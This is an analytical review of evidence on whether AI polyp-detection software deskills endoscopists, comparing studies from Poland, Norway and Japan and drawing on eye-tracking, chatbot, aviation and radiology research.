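A nonsignificant result is informative only if its confidence interval excludes changes that would matter. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing phase 3 with phase 1 was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Their phase 1 rate was 28.3%, which is odds of 0.395 (28.3 ÷ 71.7). Multiplying these odds by the lower limit of 0.76 gives odds of 0.300, or a rate of 23.1%. The upper limit gives a rate of 30.7%. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of a little over two.

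The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside this range. It would have lowered the Norwegian starting rate by nearly seven points, to 21.4%. So the trial gives fairly good evidence that these experienced doctors did not have a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate. But the Polish estimate's own interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps the trial's. The ratio of the two odds ratios is 0.74, with an interval of 0.54 to 1.03, so chance could just about explain the whole difference between the studies. The comparison is also rough because one odds ratio is for adenomas and the other is for polyps above a certain size.

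Changes in the patients also make the results harder to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and referral reason in their main model, but they included a factor in that model only if it showed some association by itself (a P value below 0.1). The switch from phase 1 to phase 3 did not meet this threshold and was left out, so the odds ratios of 0.93 and 1.03 adjust for which doctor did the examination but not for differences between patients.

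Among the experienced doctors, the share of surveillance patients fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. Doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more in about half of these patients, compared with a quarter of those with symptoms. If each doctor had kept the same detection rate as in phase 1, the group would have reached 29.0% in phase 3 instead of 27.2%. Changes in referral reasons would explain about 0.6 of those 1.8 percentage points, leaving even less of the decline to attribute to AI.

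For the inexperienced doctors, the adjustment would probably have the opposite effect. Their phase 3 patients had a median age of 61, up from 56, and only 15.1% had inflammatory bowel disease, down from 25.8%. Polyps are more common in older patients and less common in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, so detection should have risen. Some of the shift may reflect which doctors were still contributing examinations, in which case the odds ratio already accounts for part of it. Still, the change in patients could have hidden a modest loss of skill.

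Growing experience could also hide a loss of skill. The average phase 3 examination by an inexperienced doctor took place 23.8 months after that doctor's first colonoscopy in the study, compared with 6.8 months for phase 1. Doctors who are still learning ought to improve in that time, with or without AI. Pedersen and colleagues call this a "time effect" and accept that it makes the change between phases hard to interpret. It is somewhat reassuring that time since the first colonoscopy had no significant effect on PDR-5 in their data, but the inexperienced group performed fewer phase 3 examinations than the 688 the researchers had planned.

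As in the Polish analysis, the statistical model assumes that AI changed every doctor in a group by the same factor. A strict check counts each of the six experienced doctors as one observation, however many examinations they performed. The average change is then +0.5 points, with an interval of −7.1 to 8.0. This interval is too wide to rule out the Polish fall of six points for doctors in general.

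It is also unclear how much the experienced doctors used what the software showed them. It had no measurable effect on their detection while it was on (odds ratio 0.92, 0.76 to 1.12). Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to a tool meant to improve their performance, and note that several found its sound disturbing or its false alarms tiring. A doctor who pays little attention to the squares is unlikely to become dependent on them. The inexperienced doctors are a better test of dependence because they clearly benefited, but their phase 3 results are weaker.

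The doctors had agreed to the use of their data and had taken a course on the study protocol. They knew that researchers were comparing their detection with and without AI. This may have made them search more carefully after the AI was removed than they otherwise would have.

### Polyps under 5 mm and the first weeks after removal

PDR-5 would not show a decline confined to small polyps. Suppose a doctor finds an adenoma in 30 of 100 patients, and in six of the 30 the only adenoma measures 3 mm. If the doctor stops noticing adenomas of that size, ADR falls from 30% to 24%, but PDR-5 does not change. The Polish ADR fell by about that much, and advanced adenomas, which tend to be larger, were not found less often. If the adenomas that the Polish doctors stopped finding were mostly small, the Norwegian measure could not have shown the same loss.

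This is a real possibility because CADe helps most with small polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not capture CADe's full effect. A lasting decline in detecting larger polyps would be more serious, and the trial offers moderate evidence against a big decline of that kind.

Pedersen and colleagues instead explain the contrast with Poland by saying that any deskilling fades after the AI is removed. This would account for the Norwegian result only if doctors recovered fairly quickly, because the average phase 3 examination came only about four months after the average phase 2 examination for experienced doctors, and about six months after for inexperienced doctors. A doctor who missed more polyps for the first two or three weeks and then recovered would show little or no change over the whole phase. Splitting phase 3 by time since removal would test the idea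 directly, ideally with more than 100 examinations per doctor, because two weeks of one doctor's work is far too little to measure a detection rate.

### Japan: AI in half of the rooms

The Japanese study is useful here because its doctors, like the Polish ones, kept using AI throughout. From January 2021 to December 2023, Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital had a CADe system called EndoBRAIN-EYE in half of its endoscopy rooms. The hospital divided patients equally between rooms with and without it, but did not randomise them. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part, and each worked both with and without the software.

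Of 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy, the researchers excluded 13,245, including those with known polyps and those examined by a novice. They then used propensity score matching to make the two groups comparable. They estimated each patient's probability of being examined in a CADe room from referral reason, age, sex and bowel cleanliness, paired patients who had similar probabilities but went to different kinds of room, and dropped those without a partner. Matching balances only the characteristics used to estimate the probability. It left 2,356 patients in each group.

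A conference abstract about the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), reports an adenoma detection rate of 40.5% with computer-aided detection and 32.4% without it. Doctors found sessile serrated lesions in 6.9% of patients with it and 4.5% without it. Detection of advanced adenomas did not clearly differ, at 4.1% with it and 4.7% without it.

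Unlike the experienced Norwegians, these doctors found considerably more with the software on, with an ADR eight points higher. That gap is not evidence for or against deskilling, because it would be just as wide if the software had helped less and the doctors had become worse without it. Okumura and colleagues used a cumulative summation (CUSUM) chart to determine whether the unassisted rate changed over the three years.

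### How a CUSUM chart works

A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of successes and failures, so it shows a persistent change sooner than quarterly averages do. The standards in the following example are invented.

1. Choose two rates to tell apart. Here an ADR of 35% is acceptable and 25% is unacceptable.
2. Work out how strongly each result favours one rate over the other. A colonoscopy without an adenoma is 0.75 ÷ 0.65, or 1.15 times, as likely from a doctor at the unacceptable rate. A colonoscopy with an adenoma is 0.35 ÷ 0.25, or 1.4 times, as likely from a doctor at the acceptable rate.
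3. Turn these ratios into scores by taking logarithms and rescaling them so that the two scores add up to 1. Each colonoscopy without an adenoma then adds 0.3 to the total, and each one with an adenoma subtracts 0.7.
4. Draw two lines, one above zero and one below. With these scores, a total of −4.6 means that the results are nine times as likely at the acceptable rate, and +4.6 means that they are nine times as likely at the unacceptable one.
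5. Plot the total after every examination and see whether it crosses a line.

If the doctor finds an adenoma in 20 of the first 50 patients, the total is 30 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.7 = −5, which is below the lower line and counts as acceptable. With 10 such patients, the total is +5, which counts as unacceptable. With 15, it is zero, and the result is inconclusive.

Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors by the ADR each had before the software arrived. For the high detectors (25% or more), the chart for unassisted colonoscopies went below the acceptable line, and the researchers interpret its course as faster learning. For the low detectors, it stayed between the two lines. The researchers conclude that unassisted detection "was maintained and did not decline over time".

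The result for the high detectors is more convincing. Doctors selected for a high earlier rate would tend to fall back a little through regression to the mean, but these doctors did not. The low detectors should have improved slightly for the same reason, but they did not. A CUSUM chart that stays between the lines also does not establish that performance is stable. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* nevertheless treats this result as evidence that the low detectors did not decline, and describes CUSUM as independent of sample size. A CUSUM chart can be read after any number of examinations, but it is more likely to be inconclusive when it covers only a few. The matched data contain an average of about 44 unassisted colonoscopies per doctor, fewer than the 50 in each block that the researchers used for testing.

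A bigger limitation is that a CUSUM chart compares doctors with a fixed standard, which may be well below what they used to achieve. In the invented example, a doctor with an ADR of 45% would cross the acceptable line after about 31 examinations. If that doctor's ADR dropped to 38%, the slope would be gentler and the total would take about 58 examinations to cross the line, but the doctor would still be rated acceptable.

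The chart also included only colonoscopies from the study period, after the software was in place. In Poland, the fall appeared within about three months of AI being introduced. A similar early drop in Yokohama, followed by steady or improving results, might not have shown up as a decline. The chart is still evidence against the idea that doctors who alternate between AI and standard colonoscopy get a little worse each year.

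Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study had no comparison hospital without the software. The editorial adds that the evidence comes from a single centre and does not cover beginners, and that the study team included developers of the CADe system.

### Did doctors find more cancers without AI?

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out a more alarming pattern in the Japanese study. Adenomas of 6 mm or more, adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (cells that already look close to cancerous) and invasive cancers all made up a larger percentage in the group without CADe. The rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the group with CADe. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing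 their attention to trivial ones.

Okumura and colleagues gave the number of lesions behind the percentages in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). These numbers show that the percentages cannot refer to patients. The group without CADe had 2,356 patients, but if its 31 cancers are 1.8% of the total, that total is about 1,720. Its 79 high-grade adenomas, at 4.6%, imply the same total. In the CADe group, 72 high-grade adenomas at 3.0% imply a total of about 2,400. The totals are almost certainly lesions, and doctors found many more of them with CADe.

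| Finding | Group | Number | Reported percentage | Number per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | With CADe | 72 | 3.0% | 3.1 |
| High-grade adenomas | Without CADe | 79 | 4.6% | 3.4 |
| Invasive cancers | With CADe | 16 | 0.7% | 0.7 |
| Invasive cancers | Without CADe | 31 | 1.8% | 1.3 |

A percentage of lesions is misleading here. When the software helps doctors find hundreds of extra small polyps, serious lesions become a smaller share of the total, even if doctors find just as many of them. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears, and the gap between 79 and 72 could easily be due to chance. The comparison of adenomas of 6 mm or more probably has the same flaw, because Henry and East took it from the same supplementary table.

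There were still almost twice as many cancers without CADe, although the P value rises from the reported 0.001 to roughly 0.03. Distraction by green boxes elsewhere on the screen is an unlikely reason, because the cancers had a mean diameter of 20.6 mm and doctors would have had to overlook about half of them. Okumura and colleagues think unrecorded differences between the patients are more likely. With 47 cancers in all, chance could also have contributed.

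If they are right about the patients, their explanation also weakens the study's main result a little. People with more disease would have tended to go to the rooms without CADe for reasons the matching did not capture. This would inflate the unassisted detection rate, and if the tendency grew over the three years, it could hide a decline.

### Comparing the colonoscopy designs

Reviewers differ on how much evidence there is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of changes in unassisted performance only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the research inconsistent, citing an observational study that found a decline and a prospective trial that found neither upskilling nor deskilling. The reply to Henry and East also cites a retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues, *Impact of introducing artificial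 intelligence on colonoscopy* (2025), and a study of six recently trained doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025). The reply concludes that the studies vary too much in period, population and method for a definitive answer.

A much larger American study, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), reports that ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 veterans' facilities that received GI Genius and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. With over 334,000 colonoscopies and a control group, this is good evidence that having the software available raises detection overall. But the study compared facilities by whether they had the software, so it does not isolate what doctors at the equipped facilities find when they work without it, and it does not resolve the disagreement.

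The table compares the three studies that tracked unassisted detection in practising doctors.

| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | Okumura and colleagues, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI during the unassisted examinations | Interleaved, by date | Removed | Interleaved, by room |
| Unassisted baseline before AI | Yes, three months | Yes, about 100 examinations per doctor | Used only to sort doctors into two groups |
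| Measure | ADR | PDR-5 | ADR, on a CUSUM chart |
| Duration | About three months on each side of introduction | November 2021 to June 2025, in three phases | Three years with AI in use |
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 with more than 1,000 colonoscopies and 7 with 100 to 1,000 | 53, novices excluded |
| Unassisted result | Odds ratio 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), inexperienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | High detectors improved, low detectors showed no clear change |
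| Changes over time that could mislead | Screening stopped and the patients changed, which could imitate a loss | Doctors gained practice, which could hide a loss | Doctors gained practice and there was no comparison hospital, which could hide a loss |

The results in the Japanese column are hard to reconcile with either of the two simplest explanations for the difference between Poland and Norway. If the effect of AI fades after removal, it should still have been visible in Yokohama, where AI was never removed. If the loss is confined to polyps under 5 mm, it should still have lowered ADR there, because ADR counts adenomas of every size. Each explanation therefore needs an extra assumption, for example that the loss in Yokohama came early and stayed constant, so the chart could not show it.

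A change in the Polish patients would explain, without that assumption, why detection fell in Poland but not in the other two countries. Greater reliance on the software among the Polish doctors would also explain it, but none of the three studies measured reliance. The other two results make the Polish fall look less like a general consequence of using AI. But all three results are still compatible with a temporary decline of a few points on days without AI among doctors who use it on other days.

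## Why detection might fall: less searching or lost ability

Whether a decline in detection on days without AI would be temporary depends on its cause. Doctors might search less carefully because they have come to rely on the software, lose an ability they no longer practise, or move their attention to other parts of the examination. These causes can overlap, but they should differ in how quickly detection falls and how easily it recovers.

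### Searching less

Under the reduced-search explanation, an endoscopist learns that the software marks most polyps almost as soon as they appear. Scanning the whole picture then seems less worthwhile, so the doctor looks mostly near the middle of the screen and waits for the software to mark something. With repetition, this becomes a habit that continues when the software is off. The Polish team has described its result in similar terms. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it.

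In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues pointed to a possible sign of such complacency in an eye-tracking study, *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed 29 short colonoscopy clips to 11 experienced and 10 novice viewers. Each person watched every clip twice, three weeks apart, once with the squares from GI Genius and once without, wearing glasses that recorded their eye movements. Seventeen clips contained a single polyp. The other 12 contained none, but the software had mistakenly marked something in each.

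The viewers' eyes travelled a median of 249 cm without the software's squares and 233 cm with them, about 6% less. In the clips without polyps, the distance fell 11%, from 369 to 330 cm. Troya and colleagues suggest that viewers kept their gaze still while waiting for a square to appear. The software did not change how many polyps they found (a median of 16 out of 17 either way) or how quickly they found them. It led them to mistake normal lining for a polyp more often, in a median of six clips instead of four.

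The viewers' gaze paths may have been shorter simply because the squares attracted their eyes. Viewers looked at false squares for 44% of the time they were on screen, and eyes that rest on a square cover less distance however hard the viewer is trying. The viewers also could not steer the camera, and nobody tested them again after months of using the software. The experiment is therefore good evidence that CADe changes how people look while they are using it, but only weak evidence about what they do after it is switched off.

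It is unclear whether shorter eye movements are worse. Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, tracked the gaze of five expert endoscopists during 158 live colonoscopies, excluding time spent examining and removing polyps. In examinations that found an adenoma, the doctors' eyes moved an average of 29.9 pixels every 30 milliseconds, compared with 33.3 in the others. This 10% difference is about as large as the one Troya and colleagues found in clips without polyps, but here the shorter movements went with better results. The doctors also spent more time looking at the bottom edge of the picture when they found an adenoma (13.7% against 9.6%). The study had only five doctors, and differences between patients could partly explain the results, but they suggest that where doctors look is more informative than how far their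 eyes move.

A later trial supports this. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a system that tracks endoscopists' eyes from the monitor and guides them towards the edges of the picture. Among 18 endoscopists, ADR was 53.3% with this guidance and 39.2% without it, although observation time was similar, at 8.4 and 8 minutes. The doctors knew when they were receiving guidance, which may have made them try harder in general. Still, if looking at the edges more often can raise ADR by 14 points, looking there less often could plausibly lower it by six, without any change in what the doctor can recognise. The guidance made no clear difference to the detection of advanced adenomas, which also held steady in Poland.

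Researchers have started to record gaze while endoscopists work with AI. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy*, collected such recordings from stored video and in real time. A trial listed by Syfrah aimed to enrol 52 participants to study how CADe affects gaze during live colonoscopy. To test for a lasting habit, researchers would need recordings of the same doctors working without AI, before they started using it and again several months later.

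### Ten minutes of help from a chatbot

Reduced effort can explain the Polish result only if it persists when the AI is off. There is some experimental evidence that this can happen, although from a very different setting. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on fractions and reading comprehension, with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant that already had each solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The control group did the same problems without AI. Each experiment lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, so the AI group had the assistant for roughly ten.

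The table shows the results on the last three problems, which both groups did alone.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably exaggerated. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could have the assistant solve them. This removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

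These gaps more plausibly reflect people giving up than losing skill, because adults do not forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so people who skipped a problem were choosing not to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect that speed, and working alone then feels harder than it otherwise would.

Skipping can account for only about half of the difference, though. In the first experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 17 points lower and its skip rate was 9 points higher, so even if people could have solved every extra problem they skipped, a gap of 8 points would remain. The same calculation leaves 3 points in the second experiment and 6 in the third. Some of the remaining gap may come from carelessness, which is also a lack of effort. Some probably comes from missed practice, since the control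 group had just worked through the earlier problems unaided. Such practice helps people who are rusty at fractions, but it matters much less for endoscopists who have performed thousands of colonoscopies.

How people used the assistant also seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use it, so this comparison does not establish cause. For finding polyps during colonoscopy, a square on the screen is more like an answer than a hint, because it shows exactly where to look.

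The participants were paid a flat fee for abstract problems and had no patient to worry about. Liu and colleagues also tested them immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect would have lasted even an hour. The experiments show that help from AI can reduce effort on the very next task, but not that it does so in doctors who work without AI the next day.

### Losing an ability through lack of practice

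The case for decay starts from a general finding about skills, which is that they weaken when people stop using them. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, apply this to AI in four steps:

1. People can stop using part of a skill while they continue to do the task, if a machine takes over that part.
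2. Skills that depend on thinking tend to fade faster than those that are mainly physical.
3. AI assistants take over more of the thinking than older forms of automation do, so the user's skill should fade faster.
4. The user may not notice, because the task continues and the results remain good.

A radiologist who reads scans every day with an AI assistant may become worse at noticing subtle abnormalities alone, yet still feel as skilled as ever. Macnamara and colleagues present this as a theory. Their evidence comes mostly from aviation because they knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

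Pilots seem to fly less precisely by hand when they rarely practise. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, disabled the autopilot during a simulated approach to Munich and measured how far 57 pilots strayed from the ideal path. The 27 long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flight hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous month. The 30 short-haul first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) went outside the limits allowed for keeping a pilot's licence. The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, which could also explain the difference.

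*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study of 126 randomly selected pilots, separated rank from practice by including captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul routes. Type of route was the strongest predictor of precision, with long-haul pilots performing worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. Because long-haul pilots also make far fewer flights, the comparison is stronger evidence of the effect of lack of practice than of automation itself.

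Finding a polyp has little in common with holding an aircraft on its path, so pilots' thinking skills may be a better comparison. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, and their aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact. When flying from basic instruments, they left the assigned course on only one of 48 occasions during the arrival phase.

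The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. All 16 had trained in this kind of navigation, but none still practised it. When the researchers introduced a fault in the altimeter, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, yet 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

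Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the ability to do it themselves. If so, years of reduced effort while the automation is on could erode their skill. But the correlation may only mean that distraction made pilots fly worse that day. The study also has no measurements from before the pilots came to rely on automation, so the weakness it found may not be a decline.

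Pilots may be poor judges of their own decline, as Macnamara and colleagues would expect. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, Flight Safety Foundation, 2010) describes 30 airline pilots who believed they had kept a high level of skill. Without automation, they flew all five test manoeuvres below the US certification standard.

These findings apply only partly to CADe. An autopilot flies the aircraft, while CADe only draws squares on the video. The endoscopist still steers the camera, opens the folds, watches the picture and decides whether each marked spot is a polyp, so much of the skill remains in use. It is also unclear which of the pilots' skills is most like recognising a polyp. If it is like scanning instruments, it should last well, but if it is more like noticing a fault and working out what is wrong, it could fade much sooner.

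### Moving attention to other tasks

Skill reallocation and decay both begin when clinicians practise the automated part of their work less, but Van de Sande and colleagues describe reallocation as a gradual shift of attention to other tasks. It also differs from automation bias, which is a momentary error at the bedside.

They think this is not harmful in itself, and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilots. It becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. So a fall in unassisted detection might be acceptable if it allows better work elsewhere, as long as someone makes sure the fall does not go too far.

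Reallocation is therefore compatible with both of the other explanations for the loss. A doctor who watches each frame less closely is searching less, and one who does so for years may lose the ability. Reallocation adds the claim that something else improves. The Polish study did not measure whether anything did.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below follow from the steps of each explanation. The time spans are rough estimates, because nobody has measured them in endoscopists.

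| | Reduced search effort | Decay of an unpractised ability | Skill reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of onset | Days or weeks, once the doctor trusts the software | Months or years, and slower if much unassisted work continues | Weeks for attention, much longer for ability |
| Recovery after removal | Days or weeks | Gradual, with renewed practice | Quick if only attention has moved |
| Effect of experience | Depends on how much the doctor relies on the software | Recent practice protects more than years in the job | Larger in doctors who know where else attention is useful |
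| Warning that the AI is off | Restores most of the loss | Makes little difference | Restores detection, at some cost to the other tasks |

The row on experience is the least certain. If detection falls because doctors search less, the drop depends on their trust in the software, which varies for reasons other than experience. Veterans may therefore be affected even if searching is second nature to them. Most of the late-career doctors whom Barkun and colleagues interviewed had stopped using CADe, which would protect them whatever their skill. As for skill decay, *Flying the Needles* suggests that a long career offers little protection without recent practice.

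A doctor can know that the software is off and still search in the way that has become habitual. Macnamara and colleagues write that complacency, unlike lost skill, ends when the automation is removed. If that were strictly true, complacency could not explain a fall in detection on days without AI, when the Polish doctors could presumably tell that no squares were appearing. The effort explanation therefore requires a search habit that continues even when doctors know the AI is off. A reminder to search every fold without help is a stronger intervention than the absence of squares, and the table's row on warnings refers to such a reminder.

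### How the predictions fit the colonoscopy results

The clearest evidence against decay is how quickly detection fell in the Polish study. The analysis included an average of only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies for each of the 19 doctors. Their true exposure was higher, because this count leaves out any AI-assisted screening examinations and the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, but it was still small for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000. They also did almost half of their diagnostic work in that period without AI. The long-haul captains, by comparison, made about a fifth as many landings as the short-haul first officers.

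Osmani objected in the Science Media Centre reactions that three months is very short for losing a skill after 27 years. The 27 years matter less than they appear to, since long experience did not protect the pilots. Three months is not impossibly short either. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which people who had just learned to fly on instruments lost much of the necessary thinking skill after four months. But those people had stopped flying altogether, whereas the Polish doctors never stopped searching for polyps unaided. The objection is therefore a strong one against decay of skill but a weak one against a change in effort, which Liu and colleagues observed within minutes.

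The Japanese results are also evidence against skill decay, because decay should have made unassisted detection steadily worse over three years of interleaved use. They are weaker evidence against reduced effort, because it could have caused an early drop that the analysis missed.

In Norway, experienced doctors had no large lasting loss of detection skill some months after the software was removed. This fits the explanation that doctors search less while using the software, because they would have had time to return to their old habits. They may also never have relied on the software, since it did not improve their detection while it was on. A large loss of ability fits the Norwegian result less well, unless doctors can relearn what they lost within a few months.

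In Poland, the number of adenomas found per affected patient stayed steady. This fits lapses of attention better than lost ability, which should make doctors miss a faint adenoma here and there. However, a change in the patients would explain it equally well.

Reallocation fits the evidence less well. If the doctors had used the attention they saved to expose more of the lining, days with AI should have produced the best results, because the software would have had more of the lining to analyse. But ADR on those days was lower than before the software was introduced. This is a weak test, because changes in the patients could have hidden an improvement, and ADR does not measure better judgement about which lesions matter.

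If AI caused the Polish fall, reduced search effort is the most likely mechanism. This explanation needs caution because it could fit both a drop in Poland and no drop in Norway, depending on how much the doctors relied on the software. None of the colonoscopy studies tested how doctors respond to a warning, which would best distinguish reduced effort from lost ability. The closest evidence is a mammography experiment on expected support, described in the next section.

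### Measurements that could separate them

Withdrawal time is the easiest thing to measure because many endoscopy units already record it. But an unchanged time would not rule out reduced effort, since a doctor could spend the same time searching less carefully, for example by looking mostly at the middle of the screen. In the gaze guidance trial, ADR rose by 14 points with almost no change in observation time, and Ishibashi and colleagues found no significant difference in gaze patterns between fast and slow examinations.

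Gaze recordings could show whether doctors are searching less or have lost the ability to recognise polyps. Researchers could record the video and the doctor's eye movements on days without AI, then run the detection software on the video to find polyps the doctor missed. The search failed if the doctor's eyes never went near a missed polyp, and recognition failed if they rested on it for a second before moving on. An increase in search failures after months of AI use would support reduced effort, and an increase in recognition failures would support lost ability. This method would still overlook polyps that the software cannot recognise and those behind folds that the doctor never opened. The hidden polyps matter because careless handling of the camera is also a form of reduced effort.

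The most direct test of ability is to give doctors a fixed set of clips with known answers, without AI, before they start using the software and again some months later. Researchers would tell them that the software is off, that some clips contain polyps and that the score counts, so that they pay full attention. A lower score the second time would point to lost ability. Because the clips stay the same, a change in patients could not explain the drop, so this design avoids the biggest weakness of the Polish study.

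The clips would have to be difficult, because a test that almost everyone passes leaves little room to detect a change. Troya and colleagues' viewers, for example, found 16 of 17 polyps. There would also have to be many clips, because chance could easily explain a fall in one doctor's score from 80% to 72% on 100 clips with polyps. The same average fall across 19 doctors would be convincing if most of them had declined.

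If scores on the clips held steady while ADR fell in routine work, lost ability would be an unlikely cause, but reduced effort and a change in patients would remain possible. Researchers could then randomly assign some days without AI to begin with a reminder to search every fold. The reminder might help any doctor, so researchers would also need to test it on colleagues who had never used AI. If it raised detection much more among the AI users, they had probably been searching less than they could. To test for reallocation, the same study would need to measure how much of the lining doctors expose and how accurately they judge the polyps they find. If neither improved as detection fell, reallocation would not explain the drop.

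## Evidence from radiology and dermatology

Loss of skill should be easier to detect in radiology and dermatology than in colonoscopy, because much of the work is reading still images, and clinicians can be retested on these without AI. No published study appears to have tested radiologists or dermatologists this way before they started using AI and again afterwards. Many experiments have studied radiologists and dermatologists working with AI. Articles about deskilling sometimes cite these experiments, but they measure other things.

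### Which studies can show deskilling

The studies fall into three groups, depending on what the researchers compare.

| Type of study | Comparison | What a worse result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| After exposure | Clinicians working alone before a period of AI use, and alone again later | Deskilling, or a lasting habit of searching less |
| Expected support | Clinicians who know AI will help them, and clinicians who know it will not | Reduced search effort while AI is in use |
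| Wrong advice | Clinicians whose AI is wrong, and clinicians whose AI is right or absent | Automation bias |

Only after-exposure studies can detect deskilling, because only they test clinicians without AI both before and after a period of using it. Experiments on the effects of expecting AI support or receiving wrong AI advice may last only a session or two, and their participants may never have used AI before. Participants who are new to AI have had no chance to lose skill from using it.

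Clinicians whose skill is intact can still follow bad advice, so experiments that give them wrong advice do not by themselves show deskilling. These experiments are the easiest to mistake for evidence of it because they produce the most dramatic numbers and involve the same worry about over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, and the drop after the human expert's advice would not be considered deskilling.

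*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 guide for sonographers, bases its section on deskilling partly on a mammography experiment in which inexperienced readers followed incorrect suggestions, which is a different problem from losing skill. The guide acknowledges that it is extrapolating and that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* is less careful. Its "real‐world example of deskilling concerns" is a qualitative study of radiology, which can record worries about reliance but cannot measure whether detection fell.

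A radiologist who has lost skill would probably be worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, so wrong advice should do more harm after years of AI use than before. Testing this would require running the same experiment, in which radiologists receive wrong AI advice, before and after those years.

### No test of unassisted radiologists before and after AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no study of radiologists' unassisted performance after exposure to AI. The search also missed the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, so it could have missed radiology studies too. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives a similarly modest account of the field evidence of lost skill: the Polish study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a Swedish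 study from December 2025, calls for further investigation of whether and how far deskilling occurs in radiology.

*Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* compared radiologists' reports before and after hospitals introduced AI for chest CT. The detection rate for lung nodules, which are small spots that may be cancer, rose from 39.3% to 55.2% at one hospital and from 46.2% to 53.5% at another. At the first hospital, the false positive rate also rose, from 2.4% to 9.8%. The later figures come from radiologists working with the AI, so they don't show whether the radiologists' unassisted detection fell.

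*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) has the same gap. It covers 389 radiologists who read CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The average radiologist diagnosed an embolism in 10.5% of scans before the AI was introduced and 12.1% afterwards. Since 309 of them read scans in the earlier period and 187 in the later one, at least 107 read scans in both. Testing those radiologists at the start, and again without AI after they had used it, would have made this an after-exposure study.

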